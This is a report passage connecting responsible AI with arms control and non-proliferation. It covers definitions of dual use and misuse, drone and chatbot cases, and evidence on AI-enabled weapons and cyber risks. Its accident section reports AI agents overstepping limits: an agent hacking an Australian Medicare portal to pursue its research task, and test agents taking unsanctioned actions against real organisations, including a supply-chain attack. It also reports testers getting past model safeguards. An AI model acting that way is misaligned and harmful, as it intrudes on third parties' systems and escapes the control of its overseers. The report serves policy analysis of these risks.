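# Connecting responsible AI with arms control and non-proliferation

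## What responsible AI, arms control and dual use mean

Responsible AI and arms control both aim to keep technology from causing harm. Responsible AI is a set of principles and practices meant to make the development and use of artificial intelligence safe, fair and accountable. Companies, universities and civilian regulators have developed it over roughly the past decade, mostly for civilian products such as software that screens job applicants, reads medical scans, recommends videos or answers questions. Arms control is older, and in it governments agree to limit the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons. It is closely related to disarmament, which is the reduction or elimination of weapons, and to non-proliferation, which means preventing weapons and the means to make them from spreading to more states or groups.

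Responsible AI and arms control overlap because much of the AI that firms build for civilian customers can also be used in weapons, cyberattacks and planning military operations. For example, a camera drone that can follow a cyclist can also follow a soldier. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General suggested that disarmament officials work with scientists, engineers and industry through what he called responsible innovation. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) applied this suggestion to AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*. Their institute, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), began a joint programme on responsible innovation in AI with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in 2023.

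"Responsible", "dual use" and "misuse" are common terms in both responsible AI and arms control. This shared vocabulary helps less than one might expect, because a software engineer and a disarmament diplomat can agree on a sentence containing all three terms while meaning different things by it.

### Responsible AI and responsible innovation

Responsible AI has no single generally accepted definition, but *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) collects the principles that most definitions share. An AI system should be safe, meaning that it performs as intended and does limited damage when it fails. It should be secure against attack and deliberate misuse. Its design and intended use should allow users to comply with the law, and its behaviour should accord with human values. It should be trustworthy, which the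 paper defines as accurate and predictable. Finally, it should be socially desirable and sustainable, meeting a social need without using up too much of what society depends on.

Security and legality bear on weapons, but for years most people working on responsible AI focused on social harms such as discriminatory algorithms and lost jobs, and left questions about war to the firms with military contracts.

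Responsible AI practitioners include companies, international organizations and government agencies. Google, Microsoft and IBM have each written principles or standards, and large AI companies commonly have a team or board to apply them. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Small firms are less well equipped, and those that Boulanin and colleagues consulted for their 2025 report commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

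Responsible innovation is the more general method and applies to any technology. It means looking for the likely harms and benefits of research or a product during development, and changing the work accordingly. Nanotechnology was one of the first fields where people tried it. Most writers quote the definition by René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate. His *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) calls it "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". The aim is innovation that is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society, both in how people carry it out and in what they sell.

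He defines each of those adjectives fairly exactly. In Europe, a product is ethically acceptable if it complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and meets the level of safety the EU has set. It is sustainable if it contributes to the EU's objective of sustainable development. It is socially desirable if it serves goals that the member states have already written into the Treaty on European Union, such as equality between women and men. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to settle what the good life is before judging a product. But the criteria are all European, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to apply the idea to a drone maker in Shenzhen or a start-up in Texas.

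Von Schomberg's examples of irresponsible innovation are more informative than the definition. In one, the Dutch government spent 300 million euros over fifteen years on a national system of electronic patient records, then abandoned it in 2011 after the senate voted it down over privacy. Engineers had driven the project from the start, and nobody had addressed who owned the data until the system was technically mature and hard to change. No one involved had bad intentions, which von Schomberg considers typical because a modern innovation rarely has a single author who could be held responsible for what others do with it.

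In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues slightly misquote von Schomberg, printing "mutually responsible" where he wrote "mutually responsive". Being responsive means changing course in reply to somebody, whereas a company can be responsible for a product, legally and in every other way, without having listened to anyone.

The same 2020 report lists the tools. Ethics review boards and similar groups discuss or monitor where research is heading. Written guidelines identify problematic outcomes, codes of conduct cover the people doing the work, and industry standards cover safe development and testing. Forecasting methods help researchers imagine a technology's effects in advance, and training teaches them to consider those effects. Companies that build the most capable AI models have added safety frameworks, which are their own published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities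 and acting on the results. Most of these tools lack the force of law, so they work only where people choose to follow them or where a funder, customer or regulator requires it.

### Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation

Boulanin and colleagues (2020) define arms control in its traditional sense as restraints that states agree on with one another, covering anything from the development of a weapon to its stockpiling and use. In their account, states usually identify a problem with a particular weapon or technology, then agree on an instrument that limits it. Each government then makes its own companies and universities comply, for example through export controls, which legally require them to get permission before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. A software firm therefore usually encounters arms control through licence applications rather than treaties.

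In everyday speech, "arms control" often includes disarmament and non-proliferation. In stricter use, the three terms have different meanings, which one treaty for each can illustrate.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 (CCW) is arms control in the strict sense. Its members may keep mines and incendiary weapons but accept rules on how they use them. One of its protocols bans blinding laser weapons, a rare case of states outlawing a weapon before any army had brought it into general use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a disarmament treaty, which required members that owned chemical weapons to declare and destroy them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by then keep them and forbids every other member to have them.

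None of the three fits only one category. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also commits its members to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons regularly remind those that have them of this promise. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention serve both to prevent new stockpiles and to confirm that old ones have been destroyed.

| Instrument | What it does | Who looks after it |
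|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | Limits nuclear weapons to five states; guarantees the others access to peaceful nuclear technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, CWC (1993) | Bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects stockpiles and industry |
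| Biological Weapons Convention, BWC (1972) | Bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Meetings of member states and a small support unit; no inspectors |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, CCW (1980) | Restricts or bans particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers | Meetings of member states and expert groups; no inspectors |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | Obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups | A committee of the Security Council |
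| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) | Coordinates export controls on nuclear goods and technology | Participating governments |
| Australia Group (1985) | Coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment | Participating governments |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Coordinates export controls on missiles, large drones and their parts | Participating governments |
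| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods | Participating governments |

The last four entries are the export control regimes, which are groups of supplier countries rather than treaties. Their members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government enforces the lists through its own laws.

Governments drew up everything in the table before today's kind of AI existed, and most of it concerns objects that can be counted or weighed. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are an important exception, because they define what they forbid by its purpose. Chlorine, for example, is lawful in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when put in a shell. The line is even harder to see in biology. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* points out that the Biological Weapons Convention leaves states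 free to do research for peaceful and defensive ends, and that in basic biology the techniques that serve human health may also serve biological warfare. An inspector who looked only at the laboratory bench could not tell the two uses apart, which is why the field has long been preoccupied with dual use.

### Three senses of dual use

The narrowest sense of "dual use" concerns weapons of mass destruction. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, published a report on the technologies behind nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It applied the term "dual-use" to technologies and products "also having legitimate applications". In this sense, the analyst starts with a weapon and identifies which of the things that go into it also have legitimate uses. The agency looked at this because how feasible it is to control an item, and how much the control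 will burden everyone else, depends on how widely the item is used for other purposes.

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink credit the agency with inventing the term. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, says only that its explicit use goes back to at least 1993.

Export control officials use the term more broadly, for any item with both civilian and military uses, whether or not it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Forge quotes the US National Research Council's 2004 definition: "technologies intended for civilian application that can also be used for military purposes". This definition doesn't imply that the military purpose is wrong. A jet engine, an encryption program and a night-vision camera may all qualify, and officials may willingly license their export to an allied army.

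Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the civilian-and-military sense of dual use to foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on vast amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, borrows two measures from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outside government can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use, and integration is how widely and deeply both sectors have built the technology into what they do. He adds a third measure, the cost of conversion, which is the time, research and testing needed to turn the civilian version into a military one.

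Foundation models look troublesome on all three counts. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could sort the wounded on a battlefield, one that answers customers' questions could go through intercepted messages, and the computers that a state sets aside for climate models can run military simulations equally well. Because the models are so general, most of the work of converting them to military use is already done, and a foreign government that monitors computer purchases learns rather little about what the computers are for.

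The widest sense of "dual use" comes from debates about the duties of scientists, especially in biology. As Forge summarises the idea before criticising it, a dual-use technology has a primary purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a secondary use that is bad and that its developers did not intend. The secondary use need not be military, so fraud and a faked recording of a politician both count. People in responsible AI normally use the term in this sense, if they use it at all.

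So wide a sense of dual use covers nearly everything, even scissors, since they can be used to stab someone. Forge argues that the category would be too large to manage if any conceivable bad use were enough, and that one must consider who is currently able and willing to do harm. His own definition is therefore much narrower than the idea he starts from. An item is dual use if weapons were not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will end up in an improvised one. A threat, in his usage, means that some group intends the harm.

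Ordinary products can be dual use. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because people have made bombs from it. An item can also become dual use and then stop being so. Scissors, for example, are dual use from an airport's security gate until their owner leaves the baggage hall. A stock of anthrax spores is not dual use because it has no good use. Spraying bacteria on gypsy moths is a dual-use technique because the same equipment could spray anthrax.

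His definition also rests on a value judgement. He counts every innovation in weapons as bad, including friendly states' work on their own defence, and he calls this an unargued assumption. A defence ministry could hardly accept it, but any definition that uses "good" and "bad" requires some such judgement. The export control official uses neither word in his definition and so avoids the problem without addressing it.

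### Misuse, diversion and lawful military use

Dual use refers to what a technology can do, while misuse is best understood as the deliberate use of a technology for a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend. Much of the confusion between the fields comes from writers who consider only the harm or only the makers' intention.

Definitions of misuse differ on whether the creator's view of the use matters. Boulanin and colleagues' 2025 report defines misuse as intentional use in a way that the creators of a technology did not intend "and would find undesirable or harmful". The UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a briefing note on the life sciences and other fields, defines it as "any unethical intended use of science, in civilian or military settings". By the second definition, a scientist who sets out to build a weapon of terror misuses science even if everything goes as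 planned.

Export control specialists take a third approach and list the harms. In *Reducing AI misuse risks*, an essay for the UN disarmament office, Brockmann finds no shared definition of AI misuse, but says that common definitions include help with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, and violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit the conduct of war. They generally don't include military use as such. However, he adds that if a firm sells an application for civilian purposes and the buyer uses it for certain military ones, that may also count as misuse, or at least require closer scrutiny.

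On this view, weapons can be misused even though their manufacturers intend them to kill. Boulanin and colleagues (2020) give the example of an army that deploys autonomous weapons that are poor at telling soldiers from civilians, with no human supervision, and accidentally hits civilians.

Diversion occurs when a technology goes to a recipient, or is used for a purpose, other than the one declared, as when a trading company orders machine tools for a tractor factory and ships them on to a missile plant. Brockmann notes that AI mostly travels in intangible form, as code, data or know-how passed between colleagues, and that every such transfer is an opportunity for diversion. Because diversion requires a declaration, the concept mostly does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The person downloading one may never have had to say who they are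 or what they want it for.

Diversion and misuse often occur together, and the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* by Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer (2025) treats them as a pair. But either can happen without the other. A machine tool diverted on its way to a tractor factory may end up making bicycles, and a buyer who told the truth about himself may still use what he bought to commit a crime.

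The remaining case is lawful military use. States may defend themselves by force, and their armies may use commercial products to do so as long as they observe humanitarian law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether international law forbids any new weapon they develop or acquire, but it does not require them to consult the manufacturer. Terms of sale are a matter between seller and buyer, so a soldier's use of a drone in breach of them is not in itself a war crime.

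### Four hard cases

The Shenzhen company DJI is the world's largest maker of consumer drones. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies were reportedly flying them. On 26 April, DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Its spokesman told Gordon (2022), a reporter for *Fortune*, that the company was acting on principle and not taking sides, and that it "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm". When the Russian embassy in Beijing later praised the military value of DJI's products, the company replied that they were for civilian purposes and that it did not support military applications, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

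Despite this, armies have used DJI's drones on a massive scale in the war, and in October 2022 the US Department of Defense put the company on its list of Chinese military companies. DJI (2022) protested that it was the only drone company to denounce and discourage military use of its products. In a second statement, DJI (2022) added that it had never marketed them for combat in any country.

If the makers' wishes determine what counts as misuse, then every one of those flights was misuse, even a Ukrainian platoon's flight to look out for approaching tanks. Many people will find that odd. Righetti and Boulanin note in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma* that Ukrainian soldiers' resourceful use of civilian drones drew admiring coverage around the world, and they acknowledge that it empowered people who were defending their country. They add that the same cheap parts and open software are available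 to a school shooter. Under the export controller's list of harms, dropping a grenade on a civilian from the same drone is misuse, but scouting for tanks is not.

Whether a drone has been diverted depends on what its buyer agreed to in the paperwork. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DJI responded*, a reply to allegations about the war in Sudan, DJI wrote that its resellers commit not to sell for combat purposes. A reseller who then supplies an army has diverted the goods, but a volunteer who buys a drone in a shop without making any such commitment and drives it to the front probably has not.

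In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenade-sized bombs from small quadcopters of the kind sold in shops. This counts as misuse on every definition, because the manufacturers did not want it, the users were terrorists, and hardly anyone would call it ethical. It is harder to say whether the drones were dual use. They were not in the 1993 sense, because a quadcopter with a grenade is not a weapon of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 did not apply either, unless somebody loaded a drone with a chemical or biological agent. Forge's definition works better, since it allows a drone to become dual use when a group intends to arm it. But he also thinks it pointless to classify objects so widely available that nobody can control their supply, which seems to describe both hobby drones and the Toyota pick-up trucks the group also favoured.

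*Yellow vs Grey Robots* describes the third case, which comes from a laboratory. Günzel writes as an engineer who works on underwater robots. Researchers paint their robots yellow so that they are easy to find in the water and recognizable as scientific equipment, while navies paint theirs grey. Günzel overheard a colleague say that when the project was over, the partner "can just paint it grey and sell it to the military". The colleague was speaking figuratively, but the remark made Günzel wonder whether he had been working for the military all along.

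The robot is dual use under the export control definition, whatever its colour, and the sale would be lawful, though it might need a licence if the navy were a foreign one. The definition of misuse based on the makers' wishes cannot settle whether the sale was misuse, because the makers did not want the same thing. Günzel built the robot to study the sea, but the partner, who also helped make it, may have had the navy in mind from the day the contract was signed. This is von Schomberg's point about innovations without a single author, and it applies to most AI systems, which people assemble from other people's data, code and models. The sale does not look much like diversion unless the partner had promised the university or a funding agency that the robot would stay in civilian hands.

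In the last case, a company licenses its chatbot to a defence ministry, under a public contract, for drafting documents and summarising intelligence reports. The maker intends this use and the ministry is the declared recipient, so there is neither misuse in the maker's sense nor diversion. Boulanin and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had lost their earlier reluctance to take military contracts. If the licence excludes selecting targets and an officer uses the chatbot to select them, that use goes against the maker's wishes and beyond the declared purpose, though it may still comply with humanitarian law. If the licence allows target selection and the officer bombs a village based on the chatbot's output without checking it, the maker may have no grounds for complaint under the contract, but the strike may well violate humanitarian law.

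Laid side by side, the verdicts look like this.

| Case | Is it against the makers' wishes? | Is it terrorism, unlawful attack or mass destruction? | Is it unethical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI drone scouting for a defending army | Yes | No | Most would say no; a pacifist would disagree |
| DJI drone attacking civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Islamic State's armed hobby drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research robot sold to a navy | Depends on which maker | No | Depends on one's view of military work |
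| Chatbot used by a ministry within its licence | No | Only if the ministry breaks the law with it | Depends on the task and on one's view of military work |

The definitions agree about terrorists and attacks on civilians, but they differ in substance, not just wording, about ordinary armies. Someone trained in arms control assumes that states have armed forces and will equip them, and asks which weapons, how many, in whose hands and under what rules. An engineer trained in responsible AI may see use by any army as a sign that something has gone wrong.

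Responsible use of a technology once meant use by the right person, but for modern products it has come to mean that the product itself is fit for everyone to use. Von Schomberg illustrates the older meaning with Bartolomeu de Gusmão, a priest who told the king of Portugal at the beginning of the eighteenth century that he had invented a flying ship. Gusmão wrote that it would carry orders to distant armies, but that its use would have to be limited because criminals would use it to escape abroad. The king gave him the sole right to perfect the machine and decreed death for anyone who copied it. Von Schomberg sees something of the older meaning in nuclear non-proliferation, under which a few supposedly responsible governments keep the weapons and the rest have to trust them.

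Military planners have since adopted the word "responsible" too. Governments have held summits on the responsible use of AI in the military domain since 2023, and a commission that grew out of them published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, through the Dutch think tank HCSS. In this setting, "responsible AI" means that armed forces use AI lawfully and humans remain responsible for its use, whereas for a company like DJI, responsibility meant trying to keep its products away from armed forces.

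Companies carry out most AI development, and an article published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that their definitions have a disproportionate influence on how risk is discussed. A definition based on the makers' wishes gives them even more influence, because a company can remove a category of misuse by rewriting its terms of service. Under such a definition, if a company that bans military customers decides to allow them, using its chatbot to summarise intelligence for a general is no longer misuse.

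## How civilian AI can contribute to weapons, attacks and conflict

Civilian AI can harm international peace and security even when nobody misuses it. In their 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three causes of harm: misuse, accidents and structural change. In an accident, a system used as intended does harm, either because it fails or because it works too well. Their example of the second is the combustion engine, which worked so well that its use spread widely and its emissions warmed the planet. Structural change comes from the progress of AI as a whole rather than from any single system, and it alters economies, armies and relations between states in ways that make conflict more likely.

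The scheme goes back to a 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, two researchers on AI policy. Writers on AI risk had mostly recognised only accidents and misuse, so they focused on the last step in the causal chain, where a particular system harms someone. The difference matters in practice for arms control because an export control officer can refuse a licence to someone likely to misuse a system, but there is no equivalent applicant to refuse when the risk is an accident or a shift in the balance of power.

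### Misuse

The best-known chemical example is a demonstration that researchers at a drug-discovery company, who meant no harm, reported in March 2022. They took a machine-learning model normally used to check new medicines for toxicity and set it to propose toxic molecules instead. It suggested about 40,000 in six hours. In *The misuse of (civilian) AI could threaten peace and security*, an essay for the UN disarmament office, Ovink and Boulanin were more worried by how easy this was than by the number of molecules. One of the company's researchers had told an interviewer that someone with ordinary programming and machine-learning skills could probably build something similar in a weekend.

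The 40,000 molecules were computer predictions, which are sometimes wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to make the substance in quantity without poisoning themselves and find a way to spread it. But the experiment exposes a weakness in controls based on lists. Customs officers check shipments against listed chemicals and families of chemicals, and a newly invented molecule may fall outside all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover a new poison as soon as somebody intended it as a weapon, because the treaty applies a test of purpose.

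In August 2025 the US company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort money from the victims. Claude selected some of the data to steal, set ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes. Although this was crime and not war, Boulanin and colleagues include it because the criminals would otherwise have needed technical skills and more people. The public knows of the case only because Anthropic examined its users' activity and published what it found. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

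Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election provides a political example. Days before the vote, just after the start of the legal "silent period" in which parties are meant to stay out of the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the election. He quickly denied that it was authentic, but it spread widely, and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Researchers still dispute whether the recording affected the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it. The case is good evidence that a cheap forgery can reach voters when candidates have little chance to respond, but it does little to show that such a forgery can change the outcome of an election.

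Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs from other things people can misuse, such as machetes and pick-up trucks, because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets the same attacker work on a much larger scale, and may occasionally make a new kind of harm possible. The Slovak and Anthropic cases illustrate the first two points. Their evidence for the third is the drug-discovery experiment, which so far covers only design.

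### Accident

The SIPRI report published in November 2025 mostly gave examples of accidents with diffuse effects. For example, chatbot errors might accumulate online until citizens no longer trusted official information in a crisis. The report judged that technical failures in most civilian uses would usually have no immediate effect on peace and security. It treated the escape of an AI system from human control as a hypothetical and highly contested scenario.

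Seven months later, an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Then, at around four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

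The direct damage was slight. OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

The delay in reporting the breach was more troubling. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese then described the breach in a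 speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed that it was disclosed so late. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

For twelve weeks, Australia did not know that a foreign company's software had been inside a government system. If its own analysts had found the traces first, they would have seen an intrusion without knowing who was behind it or why. Boulanin and colleagues fear that after a large cyber incident the public may press its government to blame and punish a particular state. Australia and the United States are allies, and this incident ended in complaints and plans for a new law. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American ministry's system, or an American company's agent entered a Chinese one, the government affected might respond less patiently.

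Like OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost track of its AI agents in 2026. It disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI followed this with an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on.

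These incidents fit the accident category imperfectly. Nobody wanted an attack, so they were not misuse by a person. But the agents did not malfunction the way a self-driving car does when it fails to detect a pedestrian. In the Medicare case, the agent kept looking for the information it needed for its task, using means that nobody had authorised.

### Structural change

Boulanin and colleagues describe four structural scenarios. In the first, AI automates so many jobs that unemployment causes unrest, while the countries that lead in AI pull ahead in science and weapons. In the second, people come to depend on AI for judgement and lose the ability to judge for themselves, which leaves them open to manipulation. The third concerns AI's use of lithium, cobalt, water, electricity and badly paid data labelling. Much of this comes from poorer countries, where competition over resources can turn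 violent. The fourth is a rivalry over access to the most capable chips and models, which is already under way.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The report describes a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls as part of China's response, but China first won such a resolution in December 2021, some ten months before the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022. The chip controls therefore aggravated an existing dispute.

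Beliefs about AI intensify the rivalry whether or not they are correct. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, published a strategy paper that compared the destabilising power of highly capable AI to that of nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers reject the comparison and think it distracts from present harms. But a government that accepts it has a reason to deny chips to its rivals, which gives them reason to suspect hostile intent.

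Export controls cannot stop the spread of open-weight models, because anyone can download them. Free access lets poorer countries and small firms take part in AI development, but it also helps armies and criminals, for instance to add new abilities to commercial drones. Restricting access is also risky, because a state that feels strategically inferior may try to compensate with trade measures or new weapons. Boulanin and colleagues find the arguments for and against restricting access plausible and do not choose between them.

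The closer an open model is to the best closed models, the more capability it makes freely available. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, and the gap narrowed while American chip controls were in force, although it might have narrowed faster without them. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

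### How experts rate the risks

SIPRI and the UN disarmament office asked experts from government, academia, civil society and industry about misuse of AI. The experts rated their concern from 0 to 5 in three domains: cyberattacks, physical attacks, and political purposes such as surveillance, deception and persuasion. For each domain, they also chose one of three descriptions of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound: it was game-changing because it introduced new threats, it mainly expanded existing threats, or it changed the typical character of existing threats. Finally, they said which domain should be the international community's primary concern.

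| Domain | Highest rating (5) | Average rating | "Game-changing" | Primary concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 21 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 21 |
| Political purposes | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 21 |

The organisers invited the respondents to a series of dialogues, so they were not a random sample. One or two more participants could have reversed the order of cyber and political threats in the "game-changing" column, but the gap between the ratings for political and physical misuse is too wide for so few people to reverse. Only one person gave physical attacks the highest rating, yet five chose them as the primary concern. Some respondents may have thought such attacks less likely but worse, or different people may have answered the two questions, since the question about the primary concern drew 21 answers and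 no other drew more than 15.

A larger defect for arms control is that "physical attacks" in the poll covers everything from an armed hobby drone to a pathogen, so the answers provide little information about weapons of mass destruction in particular. The poll also had no questions about accidents or structural change. When those came up in discussion, the experts disagreed about both their likelihood and their severity, but they disagreed only about the severity of misuse.

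Boulanin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to familiarity bias. AI specialists notice what a new model can do that the last one could not. Specialists in a particular weapon compare the model with earlier technologies that also alarmed people, and they know how many other things an attacker must get right. On biological weapons, AI researchers tend to worry that models make the necessary knowledge easier to obtain. Biosecurity experts reply that intent, money and practical ability matter too, and that past state programmes found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce.

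An AI specialist can be right that a model makes a successful attack ten times more likely, and a biosecurity specialist can also be right that the attack remains very unlikely. In an invented example, an attacker must succeed at four independent things (knowledge, materials, production and delivery), with a one in ten chance at each. The chance of succeeding at all four is one in 10,000. A model that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise it to one in 1,000. Evidence on whether AI also helps with production, and on how many people are trying, would settle more of the argument.

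Funding and geography also affect the ratings. By some accounts, philanthropic foundations spent $110 million to $130 million in 2024 on research into speculative catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Critics accuse them of drawing attention away from existing harms. Experts from the Global South, or who study it, more often rank inequality and ecological damage first.

### Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

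Early experiments supported the weapons specialists. Around 2023, teams at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people use chatbots to help plan a hypothetical biological attack. In January 2024, RAND reported no statistically significant difference between plans made with a chatbot and plans made with the internet alone. Palayer drew on both experiments and a December 2023 meeting of experts in *Unpacking the concerns around AI and biotechnology*, and concluded that AI did not by itself fundamentally increase the likelihood of biological attacks. The chatbots made things up and lacked the tacit knowledge that people acquire by working in a laboratory.

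That judgement concerned models that are now several generations old. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 advanced models. According to MLex's summary, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the best models far surpassed experts with doctorates in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and testers could still get past the safeguards of every model they tried. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), stressed that these were controlled tests, not real-world use.

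How much AI appears to help depends a good deal on what researchers measure. Answers to questions are the easiest to measure. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. This result bears directly on Palayer's point about tacit knowledge, because the questions cover troubleshooting that textbooks leave out.

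Written plans are a step closer to an actual weapon. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25% to participants who had only the internet and 63% to those who could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Each group had only about ten people, but the result still differs sharply from RAND's finding.

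In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

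The studies suggest that by 2025 AI models had largely overcome the shortage of written expertise but had not yet made novices competent at laboratory work. The participants in Hong's trial were beginners, however, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best models available in late 2026.

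Specialised biological models raise a separate problem, because they help with design and may be free to download. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving hazardous data out of the training of open-weight protein models was an effective precaution and did little damage to the models' other abilities. However, further training by somebody else might undo its effect.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

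Attacking a computer network does not require a laboratory, so a model that has the knowledge can often carry out the attack too. Tests of cyber ability are therefore closer to the real activity than tests in biology are. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of human entrants.

AISI tracks progress by the length of task, measured in human experts' time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. At the revised rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

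Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, compared two successive OpenAI models on finding flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the highest grade, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the grades are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, and the improvement between models is easier to trust than the grades.

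AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test of the two models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the institute had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and its builders had planted no weakness for a model to find. A security company helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems and gave them no further help.

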